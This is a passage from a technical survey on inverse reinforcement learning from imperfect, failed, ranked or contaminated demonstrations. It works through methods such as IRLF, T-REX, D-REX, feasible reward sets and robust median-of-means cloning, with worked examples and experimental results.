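| HalfCheetah | 1,208 | 3,540 | 3,149 | 960 |
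| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 9,351 | 83 | 723 |

Much of the other methods' error came from training on mixed styles. On Hopper, SSRR, which supplied REPRESENT's first two steps, learned a reward that correlated at only 0.58 with the true reward when trained on both styles together. When trained on each style separately, it reached 0.93 and 0.92, close to REPRESENT's 0.95 for the shared reward.

The split is imperfect, though. On Hopper, a policy trained on R₀ plus the second style reward earned 2,893, compared with 1,692 for R₀ alone, so that style reward apparently contained something useful for the task.

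In a small human test, experimenters used a keyboard to make a simulated robot arm push a kettle to a burner, either by its body or by its handle. The score is the negative of the kettle's distance from its goal, summed over the run, so higher is better. The demonstrations averaged −123 and −174, the policy trained on R₀ scored −106, and cloned policies scored −468 and −529. The experimenters chose the two styles in advance and labelled every run, but ordinary users would probably do neither. Xue and colleagues leave inferring the labels to future work.

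REPRESENT is also vulnerable to shared mistakes. Adding noise disrupts bad habits along with good ones. If both styles include the same bad habit, the runs without it come from noisier policies and get lower scores, so R₀ can reward the habit.

### Recovering the reward without an optimal demonstrator

IRLEED and REPRESENT each select one shared reward. Another approach is to work out every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations, which researchers call the feasible reward set. Let d be a demonstrator's occupancy, the discounted share of time they spend on each state-action pair. Their shortfall under a reward r is how much less they earn than the best possible behaviour:

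S(r, d) = max_d′ r·d′ − r·d.

For an optimal demonstrator, the feasible set contains every r with a shortfall of zero. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that weaker demonstrators can narrow this set if the designer knows an upper limit on each one's shortfall. If the optimal person chooses action A over B, A must be worth at least as much as B. If someone else chooses B and loses at most 0.1, A can be worth at most 0.1 more than B. The second person adds information only by acting differently from the first.

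Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for the optimal person. Given a limit ξ_k for each demonstrator k, their feasible set is

{r : S(r, d_k) ≤ ξ_k for every k}.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set never grows. The method doesn't assume that errors cancel. With a puddle weight of θ, someone who gets wet on a share p of crossings has a shortfall per crossing of p|θ| if θ is negative and (1 − p)θ if it is positive. In the glare example, the true shortfalls are 0.15, 0.56 and 1.52 per crossing. Using these as the limits gives a feasible set from −2.94 to +0.15, which includes the true weight. But if the designer thinks everyone loses only half as much, the set runs from −1.47 to +0.08 and excludes the true weight.

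Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the limits never rule out a true reward. They then give two conditions under which the feasible rewards make the true optimal policy, with occupancy d*, optimal or nearly so. One is that some demonstrator, or a mixture of them, is close to d* and has a small limit. The other requires no one to be near-optimal. Take any wrong reward r, under which d* has a shortfall above δ. There must be a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, and a demonstrator k, such that

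- k's shortfall under r′ is at most ξ_k and at least ξ_k − δ;
- d* leads k by more under r than under r′, so (r − r′)·(d* − d_k) > 0.

It follows that

S(r, d_k) = S(r, d*) + (r − r′)·(d* − d_k) + S(r′, d_k) > δ + 0 + (ξ_k − δ) = ξ_k,

so k's constraint rules out r. If every wrong reward meets such a demonstrator, d* has a shortfall of at most δ under all the rewards that remain. The first requirement is demanding, because the designer has to know some people's shortfalls almost exactly.

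Even then, the set can include useless rewards, such as one that values all behaviour equally. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a baseline policy known to be poor.

They tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut and ignored the others, so with all 20 demonstrators, 19 made the same mistake at every shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the true optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In another experiment, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, and the final shortfall was 0.002 with their method and 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL.

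This is good evidence that complementary specialists can reveal a reward that none of them fully pursues. It is weaker evidence for using individual skill levels, because every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, however many shortcuts they knew. The maximum entropy baseline also gave everyone the same precision and did not model personal errors, so the experiment does not show how well IRLEED would have done.

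In a second test, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored solutions to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the model scored a correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method reached 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%.

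However, the poor baseline in this test wrote "unknown" for every tool. The feasible-set objective rewards distance from that baseline, so the baseline identified the shared mistake to avoid, which is information that maximum entropy IRL lacked.

### Finding the shared bias from outside the demonstrations

Some outside information is necessary because behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their way of planning. Shah and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Mindermann's proof of this. Any reward fits the data if we assume the person's planning would produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

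One remedy is to watch people do tasks whose reward the designer already knows. If the three people in the yard act as if a puddle's weight is 1.5 higher than its known value, the designer can subtract 1.5 from the other estimated weights. This only works if the bias is the same in both tasks, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. They tried learning the bias with a neural network in simulated navigation tasks. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's own planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

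Another remedy is to ask for a different kind of feedback. Someone who misjudges how a robot moves will steer it badly but may still recognise the better of two finished runs. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) suggests that a robot could choose a type of feedback that the person's bias does not affect. This would help with a faulty joystick, but not with the glare if people also judge the runs in bright sunlight.

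A small bias may do little harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found, with both simulated biases and real demonstrations, that small errors in the model of human behaviour did not lead to large errors in the learned reward. But it is hard to check that a bias is small. As *Human irrationality* (2021) points out, researchers have no direct access to a real person's reward function, and asking people about it may not help. Someone who underestimates the puddle while steering may also underestimate it when answering questions.

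## Learning from failed and ranked demonstrations instead of discarding them

People's judgements of finished runs can also make poor demonstrations useful. If someone marks a run as a failure because the robot stalled in the puddle, that run is evidence that the robot should avoid puddles, and filtering it out would discard that evidence. Wu and colleagues used confidence labels only to decide how much each step should count. Failure labels or rankings also allow a run to be used as evidence against the behaviour it contains.

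### Moving away from labelled failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum entropy IRL to two sets of demonstrations, successes D and failures F. Their method, IRLF, looks for a policy π that matches the average features of the successes and differs from those of the failures:

maximise H(π) + Σₖ cₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σₖ cₖ²

subject to μₖ(π | D) = μ̂ₖ(D) and μₖ(π | F) − μ̂ₖ(F) = zₖ for every feature k.

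Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, μ̂ₖ(D) is the average of feature k in the successes, and μₖ(π | D) is the average the policy would produce from the same starting states. zₖ is the gap in feature k between the policy and the failures. For a given gap, the best cₖ is zₖ/λ, so the last two terms add up to Σₖ zₖ²/(2λ), a bonus for behaving unlike the failures. A smaller λ makes the bonus larger.

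The learned reward is (θ_D + θ_F)·φ. IRLF updates θ_D with the usual gradient and computes the other part directly:

θ_F,ₖ = [μₖ(π | F) − μ̂ₖ(F)] / λ.

If the failed demonstrations hit an obstacle more often than the current policy does, θ_F is negative for that feature and the next policy avoids the obstacle more. If the failures reach the target as often as the successes do, the gap for that feature is small, so the failures hardly affect its weight. IRLF starts with a large λ and lowers it gradually, because sudden changes in θ_F can make the policy oscillate.

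The policy must match the successes exactly, which limits what the failures can change. Suppose the successes are the 19 dry runs and 1 wet one, and the failures all stall in the puddle. With λ = 1, θ_F is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. But the policy still has to get wet 5% of the time, so θ_D is −1.99 and the total stays at −2.94.

The failures matter more for features that the successes leave undetermined. Suppose there is gravel near a side gate. No successful demonstration starts at that gate, and every failed one that does takes the gravel route instead of the paved one and gets stuck. If the gravel weight starts at zero, IRLF moves it to −0.66 with λ = 1 and to −1.69 with λ = 0.5. The sign is right, but the size depends on the designer's choice of λ. If every ten metres of travel reduces the reward by one unit, the robot would accept a detour of about 7 metres to avoid the gravel with λ = 1, and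 about 17 metres with λ = 0.5.

### Failures in social navigation

In the main simulation, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each set of demonstrations started from five positions, and 20 binary features gave the robot's position relative to the target and the obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues compared IRLF with ordinary maximum entropy IRL trained only on the successful demonstrations, which are the ones a perfect filter would keep.

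The experiments compared IRLF with ordinary IRL in three cases. In the first, the failed runs drove into the obstacle, and in the second, they also reached the target. In the third, the successful runs ignored the obstacle, so only the failures contained information about it. Over 20 repetitions, IRLF's policies earned more of the successful demonstrators' reward than ordinary IRL's in all three cases. In the first case, ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle, while IRLF learned a low one. IRLF still did better when the successes were increased to 2,000 starting positions and the failures stayed at five.

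In the test with real data, an expert drove a telepresence robot towards a target 47 times while politely avoiding a person. The researchers then recorded 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. Since the true reward was unknown, they fitted one reward to each set with ordinary IRL, treated these as true and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six simulated repetitions, IRLF again earned substantially more of the success reward and about the same failure reward. The researchers did not run the learned policy on the robot.

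The comparison between using failures and discarding them is fairly direct because both methods learn in the same way. But all the failures came from demonstrators who pursued the wrong goal, so they contrast clearly with the successes, whereas accidental failures often contain a lot of correct behaviour. The experiments also did not test what happens if someone labels a success as a failure.

Later methods make more use of what happens within a failed run. *TW-CRL* (2025) argues that IRLF does not fully analyse patterns of failure, and adds timing information from both successful and failed runs. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) teaches a humanoid robot from a single video of a person failing. It keeps the usable motion before the failure, then has a vision-language model infer the intended outcome and generate a reward for completing the task. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the idea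 to language models and reports that including failures gives sharper, more stable estimates of the rewards behind their training on human feedback.

### Learning a reward from ranked pairs

A success label treats a perfect run and a barely adequate one alike, while a ranking can separate them. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward from pairs of runs in which someone has identified the better one. It minimises

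L(θ) = −Σ log [exp(r(τⱼ)) / (exp(r(τᵢ)) + exp(r(τⱼ)))],

where r(τ) is the total learned reward of a run and the sum covers every pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the model's probability P of ranking the pair correctly. With a linear reward, one pair changes θ in the direction

(1 − P) [φ(τⱼ) − φ(τᵢ)].

In maximum entropy IRL, every demonstration pulls the weights towards its own features. Here the worse run pushes them away.

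Suppose the features are the number of puddles a robot drives through and the distance in tens of metres, with starting weights of −0.5 and −0.1. The worse run crosses three puddles in 80 metres and the better one crosses one puddle in 70 metres. Their rewards are −2.3 and −1.2, so P = 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) = 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The gradient of log P is 0.25 × (−2, −1) = (−0.5, −0.25). Adding this gradient to the weights, with a step size of 1, changes them to −1.0 and −0.35 and raises P to 0.91.

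The better run now has a reward of −3.45, while a 60-metre run that crosses no puddles would have −2.1, so the robot can aim for behaviour nobody demonstrated. If it matched the average of the two runs instead, it would cross two puddles in 75 metres.

Ranking also removes the need for most demonstrations to be good. With 21 wet runs and 19 dry ones, a person who prefers dry wheels ranks the dry run higher in all 399 pairs of one wet and one dry run, so the puddle weight is negative. But when all the judgements agree, they determine only the sign of the weight, and its size again depends on a penalty for large weights.

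Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved when a learned reward is sure to produce a policy better than the demonstrations. It does so if

J* − J_D > δ + 2ε/(1 − γ),

where J* is the best possible reward, J_D is the demonstrators' average, δ is the largest difference in feature expectations between the learned policy and the best one, and ε is the largest error in the learned reward of any state. (The absolute reward weights must add up to at most 1.) With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 per state means the demonstrators must fall short by more than 0.4. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, as long as the reward is accurate.

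Each comparison rules out the rewards that contradict it, including the all-zero reward, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations. The same paper proved that seven random, correct comparisons remove 99% of the possible reward weights, measured by volume. Real comparisons are not random in this sense, and pairs of similar runs probably rule out mostly the same rewards.

### Robots and Atari games

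In the original tests, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained policies and ranked the demonstrations by true reward. A neural network then learned the reward from short clips of them. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the best of the nine worst demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, the policy trained with T-REX covered 46.9, and a policy trained on the true reward covered 199. T-REX failed on the four-legged Ant, where its policy covered 7.3 although the best demonstration had covered 54.6.

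The table shows the results for eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each. The last two columns come from a separate test in which crowd workers ranked the same runs. Each T-REX score is for the best of three trained policies, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
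| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

These results mattered in 2019 because earlier IRL methods had failed on Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations. Trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes its failures in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge to the difficulty of the tasks and of comparing different sections of a long game.

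A policy can score well even if its learned reward is wrong. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true scores of new runs poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

### Ranking without asking people

Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs to compare, and 324 give 52,326. One way to reduce this work is to rank runs by when they happened, assuming the learner improves with practice. On HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as ranking by true reward. *TROFI* (2025) ranks only part of a dataset, then uses the learned reward to score all of it. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) also uses T-REX on recorded data, and accepts ratings on a scale as well as pairwise comparisons.

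D-REX, the method that Brown, Goo and Niekum proposed alongside their proof, needs no judgements. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and ranks runs with less noise higher. A feature that becomes more common as noise increases gets a negative weight, and one that stays equally common gets a weight near zero.

In the yard with 19 dry runs and 1 wet one, the cloned policy gets wet 5% of the time and random behaviour 50% of the time, so D-REX learns to avoid the puddle. With 21 wet runs and 19 dry ones, the cloned policy gets wet 52.5% of the time. Adding noise then makes the runs slightly drier, so D-REX learns to seek out the puddle. Automatic ranking thus brings back the dependence on the majority of demonstrations that human ranking avoids.

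Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, add that noise does more harm at important moments, and that random noise produces only some of the ways to do a task badly. The noise curve that REPRESENT took from SSRR partly addresses the uneven harm. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (SSRR, 2020) reports a correlation of about 0.95 between its learned rewards and the true ones, compared with 0.75 for earlier work. A table-tennis robot trained with SSRR also significantly outperformed its human demonstrator.

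### Surgical electrocautery

*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applied T-REX to a robot that cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. A depth camera records the scene from one side. A neural network compresses each image into 256 numbers, and the reward depends on these numbers and the tool's position.

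In one simulated task, the robot had to touch two spheres in any order. In the other, it had to find the point where a flap of tissue was attached, which it could infer only from the flap's shape. A motion planner generated 900 runs for the first task and 1,800 for the second by moving between attachment points and random positions. The researchers ranked these runs with a reward they wrote themselves, so the study did not test human demonstrations or rankings.

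Policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded about 80% of the time on both tasks, compared with 85% and almost 90% for policies trained on the true reward. The sphere task needed 6,525 comparisons and the tissue task only 815. On real beef muscle, the robot succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two, it stopped just short of the attachment point because the real tissue looked too different from the simulated tissue. The learned policy only moved the tool into place, and a fixed side-to-side motion did the cutting.

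### Wrong and missing comparisons

T-REX can tolerate some ranking errors. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was fairly robust until about 15% of the pairs were ranked wrongly. The crowd rankings had a higher error rate in seven of the eight games, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five. However, ranking accuracy alone did not predict the outcome. The policy for Beam Rider did well with 63% of pairs ranked correctly, while the one for Enduro learned nothing with 59%. Misranking runs of nearly equal quality probably does less harm than misranking very different ones.

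Even an accurate ranking can mislead if it omits the comparison that matters. Kim and colleagues proved this with an example that is easy to adapt to the yard. The three routes are a dry path, an acceptable strip of grass, and the puddle. Someone correctly ranks grass above the puddle twice and the dry path above the puddle once, but never compares the dry path with the grass. The three rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

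The loss is 1.32 when the grass gets the whole reward, 1.42 when the grass and the dry path split it evenly, and 1.70 when the dry path gets all of it. T-REX therefore picks the grass. Adding one comparison between the dry path and the grass fixes this and gives the dry path a reward of 0.87.

Sometimes no such ranking exists. In Kim and colleagues' grid test, none of the shortcut specialists was better overall than the others. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of their reported results because it did worse on this test than both their own method and maximum entropy IRL.

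### Credit for features that go along with quality

In the worked comparison above, the better run was both drier and shorter, so both weights changed. If the person cared only about puddles, the weight on distance is a mistake, but it can't be detected from that pair. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm such mistakes do. They generated runs by adding noise to expert policies, ranked 52,326 pairs without errors, and trained policies on the learned rewards.

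| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, good runs happened to involve slightly faster joint movements, so the reward put a small positive weight on speed. The robot then spun its arm so much faster than in any training run that speed dominated the reward despite its small weight.

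The training had worked, since the learned rewards scored these policies higher than good ones. Filtering out bad demonstrations would not have helped, because the rankings were correct. Checking the reward on new pairs did not reveal the problem, because those pairs contained the same coincidences. By comparison, Karimi and colleagues' reward for the tissue task ranked fewer than 80% of new pairs correctly and still led to 80% success.

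Removing irrelevant features helped a lot in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading feature. Leaving out relevant features also did harm. In another feeding test, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward had no information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping any food on it.

Ranking errors made the false credit worse. A simulated rater who misjudged fewer than 3% of pairs caused a large drop in performance, and more data from that rater seemed to lower it further. T-REX's tolerance on Hopper may therefore not extend to other tasks. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a known failure in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

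### Compared with keeping only the best demonstrations

Brown and colleagues also tried cloning only the best of their Atari demonstrations, and found no cutoff that worked better than cloning all 12. They suspect that the cutoffs left too little data. T-REX beat the cloned policies in seven of the eight games, but in Hero it scored 0 and cloning scored 2,167.

Karimi and colleagues compared their method with policies cloned from the top 20% of the runs, from the better run of every pair, and from an equal number of expert demonstrations. It beat all three, improving on the policies cloned from expert demonstrations by 64% and 45%. Those policies had learned from good data, so the information in the bad runs cannot explain the whole advantage. Much of the advantage probably came from practice in the simulator, which the cloned policies did not have. A fairer comparison would fit a reward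 to the best runs alone and then train a policy on it in the same simulator.

Pan and colleagues came closer to this, because their method and several of its competitors all practised in the environment. Their method nearly matched training on the optimal data alone. It used the poor data mainly to identify good behaviour, so it would have added little if a perfect filter had already removed that data.

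## When an outlier can be told from a rare good demonstration

A filter needs information besides the runs themselves, because opposite goals can produce identical data. Suppose 40 people each steer the robot across the yard once, and 20 runs are dry and 20 are wet. Either of these two worlds could have produced those runs.

| | Dry world | Wet world |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | Dry wheels | Wheels washed in the puddle |
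| True puddle weight | −2.94 | +2.94 |
| Runs by 20 honest people | 19 dry, 1 wet | 1 dry, 19 wet |
| Runs by 20 people doing the opposite | 1 dry, 19 wet | 19 dry, 1 wet |
| Whole dataset | 20 dry, 20 wet | 20 dry, 20 wet |

An algorithm given the same runs in both worlds returns the same answer in both. The two true weights are 5.88 apart, so any answer is wrong by at least 2.94 in at least one world, and more runs in the same proportions would not lower that minimum. Maximum entropy IRL returns 0, which is wrong by 2.94 in both. Dropping the wet runs keeps 19 of the 20 honest runs in the dry world but only one in the wet world.

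*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same argument about data in general. If only half of a dataset is real, the other half can be a copy of the real half shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data shows which half is real.

The problem exists even with a single demonstrator, because behaviour alone does not separate a person's reward from their way of planning. Someone who always stays dry may dislike puddles and plan well, or love puddles and always pick the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to choose between these explanations, because the second takes barely longer to describe than the first. Standard IRL excludes the second by assuming that the rationality β is positive. A β of −1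 with a puddle weight of +2.94 would predict the same runs as a β of 1 with a weight of −2.94.

Copying actions has the same problem if the aim is to copy what the demonstrator would have done without errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) points out that identifying the clean expert from a corrupted one can be impossible without assumptions about the corruption, even if the clean expert always takes the same action in the same state.

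### Assumptions that break the tie

All the methods in the earlier sections add an assumption or outside information. The table shows what each kind would contribute in the yard.

| Added information | What it provides | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Most runs are good | The sign of the puddle weight | Most people share a bad habit |
| Bad runs scatter | The right behaviour, even if good runs are a minority | Bad runs agree with each other |
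| One trusted run | Odds of 19 to 1 for the right world, if the run is typical | The trusted run is a slip, or covers the wrong situation |
| A good-or-bad label on one run | Also 19 to 1, if the run is typical | The labeller has the same bias as the demonstrators |
| A ranking of one dry run and one wet run | The sign of the weight | The person ranked them for some other reason |
| Prior knowledge that puddles are bad | Which group to trust, without any labels | The designer is wrong about what people want |

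Knowing that most demonstrations are good is not enough to recover the size of the weight. If 60% of people are honest and 40% do the opposite, 41% of the runs are wet and the fitted weight is ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.36, which has the right sign but is about an eighth of the true size. A group of people who all mildly dislike puddles would produce the same data, so the designer also needs to know the share of bad runs or record several crossings per person.

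Good runs can be identified even when they are a minority, provided the bad runs err in different ways, as in Hussein and colleagues' grid test. If 30% of runs in a yard with ten routes take the right one and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, each wrong route gets about 8% of the runs, so the right route is easily the most common. But this fails if the bad runs agree. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) created such a case using a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. It reflected 80 of the 286 training runs, so that each showed the robot competently pushing the block towards a mirrored goal. The reflected runs are physically consistent, so a check for clumsy or impossible motion would not find them. A majority rule could still work with 28% of the runs reflected, but not with half.

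A trusted run breaks the tie because a typical dry run has a probability of 0.95 in the dry world and 0.05 in the wet world. One trusted dry run makes the odds 19 to 1 in favor of the dry world, and two make them 361 to 1.

Labels can take almost as little effort, but it matters which examples the expert checks. In the method of Pan and colleagues, the program reverses all its predicted labels if most of those the expert checks are wrong. On the Ant robot, a single check worked about as well as five. But on Walker2d with only poor demonstrators, 14% of the initial labels were wrong, so one randomly chosen check would wrongly reverse all the labels 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority of five. If the expert checked only the examples labelled optimal, most checks would wrongly favor reversal, because only 43% of those labels were correct.

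### How much contamination an estimate can withstand

A designer who assumes that most of the data are good still needs to know how many bad runs the method can tolerate. Statisticians measure this with the breakdown point, the smallest contamination rate at which bad data can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Lecué and Lerasle (2017) explain in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* that one bad value can do this to an average, so the breakdown point of an average of N good values is 1/(N + 1). For a median it is 1/2, the highest possible for any estimate that shifts and scales along with the data. This condition excludes estimates that ignore the data, which never break down but are useless.

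A median-of-means lies between the two. Suppose nine runs across the yard have these lengths in metres, divided into three blocks:

(58, 60, 62), (59, 60, 61), (59, 61, 60).

Every block averages 60. If a faulty sensor records the last run as 6,000 metres, the overall average jumps to 720. The block averages become 60, 60 and 2,040, and their median is still 60. A second faulty run in the same block would leave the median at 60, but one in another block would raise it to about 2,040, because two of the three averages would then be wrong.

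The median-of-means tolerates more bad runs when its blocks are smaller. With nine blocks of one run each, it is an ordinary median and can tolerate four bad runs. With larger blocks, it is closer to an average and tolerates fewer. At a contamination rate of 10%, a random block of six runs has a 53% chance of containing no bad runs, and a block of seven has only a 48% chance, so most blocks of seven are likely to contain a bad run. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that bad runs do more damage when they are placed deliberately than when they fall at random. With 20 blocks, ten bad runs among 1,000 are enough to ruin the estimate if each lands in a different block.

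Small blocks are a drawback for reward learning because they erase rare slips, as setting M too low does in robust maximum entropy behaviour cloning. In the original yard data, one run in twenty is wet, so the median is 0 and the puddle weight goes to minus infinity. Five blocks of four runs give the same result because only one block contains the wet run.

The breakdown point can also make a reward estimate look safer than it is. Adding four wet runs to the original twenty, a contamination rate of 17%, cuts the longest detour the robot would accept from 29 metres to 13. But the weight keeps its sign until the rate reaches 49%, and no finite number of added wet runs makes the weight infinite. Lecué and Lerasle instead propose counting how many outliers it takes to lose a stated accuracy, which is closer to what a designer needs to know.

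### Robust imitation with a median of means

The median-of-means cloning method of Liu and colleagues allows for an adversary who replaces a share ε of the state-action pairs. It divides the pairs into random batches and solves

min_π max_π′ median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)],

where ℓ_j(π) is the average of −ln π(a | s) over batch j. The rival policy π′ looks for a way to predict the typical batch better than π does. If π is already the expert's policy, the rival can gain little on the clean batches, and these are the majority.

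At every step, the program reshuffles the data, finds the batch with the median difference, and uses that batch to improve both policies. A batch full of wild actions usually has an extreme difference, so the program skips it.

The main theorem bounds the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's by a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ controls the probability that the bound fails, and τ is the value of the objective when training stops. The first term is the bound for clean data, but τ includes a part proportional to the contamination rate and another that comes from imperfect optimisation, so collecting more data does not guarantee an error of zero.

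The theorem requires batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs, which keeps about two-thirds of the batches clean. This allows three pairs per batch at a contamination rate of 10%, one at 20%, and none above a third. The proof also assumes that the set of candidate policies is finite and includes the expert's.

A second theorem bounds the lost reward using the square root of the distance between policies, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000, while the total reward cannot exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1. Ignoring constants, the bound is below that maximum only if the sum above is below 0.0001. The theorem therefore guarantees little on long tasks with much contamination, though the method may still work well there.

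The experiments were more encouraging. Liu and colleagues took 60,000 state-action pairs from expert policies for four simulated walking robots and corrupted up to 20% of them by replacing the actions with either random extreme values or values drawn evenly from the allowed range. The robust method performed nearly as well as cloning on clean data, while plain cloning did much worse. With 15% of the pairs corrupted, increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs did not fix plain cloning's poor performance. The robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as cloning on clean data.

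All these errors were scattered, and the states were never corrupted. The theorem covers coordinated errors too, but the experiments did not test them.

Other guarantees allow less contamination. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* learns from comparisons, and its method is guaranteed to find the outliers only if their number grows more slowly than the dataset. The guarantee would cover an increase from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 100 in 10,000, but not a constant 10%.

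*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) comes closer to learning reward weights. Its method learns an expert's linear criterion over many rounds and counts a round as corrupted if the expert's action is worse, by that criterion, than the learner's recommendation. The learner's total loss grows with the number of features plus the total size of these shortfalls, so the method doesn't have to identify the bad rounds. But it needs an upper limit on the shortfalls in advance, and if a fixed share of rounds is bad, the guaranteed bound on average loss per round doesn't approach zero.

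### When most demonstrations are bad

If good runs may be a minority, a method can return a short list of estimates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues studied this approach, called list-decodable learning. If a share α of the data is good, the list needs about 1/α entries. For the yard with 20 dry and 20 wet runs, an ideal list would contain −2.94 and +2.94.

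This is possible because bad data that resemble the good data can move the estimate only slightly, while bad data that are very different form separate clusters, each of which gets its own entry in the list. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate and requires all the estimates to lie within a small ellipse. It removes the points that stretch the ellipse too much, then groups the remaining estimates and repeats the process on each group.

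The guarantee has several conditions:

- The designer knows a lower limit on α.
- The good data are independent draws from one distribution with limited spread.
- There are enough of them. To estimate an average of d features, the dataset needs at least about d/α points.
- Each data point's loss curves upwards enough to have a clear minimum. Without this condition, the method narrows the answer to an ellipse but does not give a short list.

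For estimating an average, the best candidate's error is at most a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α), where σ measures the spread of the good data. As the fraction of good runs falls, the list gets longer and this error bound grows.

A few trusted examples are then enough to choose from the list, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *A Data Prism* (Meister, 2017) studied a similar problem in which each customer states preferences about a few items and most of the answers may be unreliable. It found that a constant number of trusted answers was enough to recover one group's preferences accurately, even if that group supplied a tiny share of the data. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) also found that a simple type of classifier can be learned when most crowd workers are adversarial.

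Nobody seems to have built a list-decodable method for reward weights, but Charikar and colleagues give a closely related result for distributions proportional to exp(θ·φ(x)). Maximum entropy IRL gives trajectories a distribution of this form when actions have deterministic outcomes. Their result bounds the divergence between the learned and true distributions by a constant times σ‖θ‖/√α.

In the yard, with α = 0.5, this expression is 0.22 × 2.94/0.71 = 0.91. A puddle weight of 0, which treats wet and dry routes as equally good, has a divergence of only 0.49 from the truth. So even if the constant were as small as 1, the bound would not exclude a robot that ignores puddles. The bound might be more useful with many features, but when two features always occur together, a robot could still predict the right routes with the wrong weights.

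The closest recent work, *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026), uses a list of candidate rewards, but only as a step in proving how much data a learner needs from optimal demonstrators. The clustering methods described earlier return several sets of reward weights, but none of these methods guarantees that one set is close to the true weights when the other demonstrations can be anything.

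### What a wrong exclusion costs

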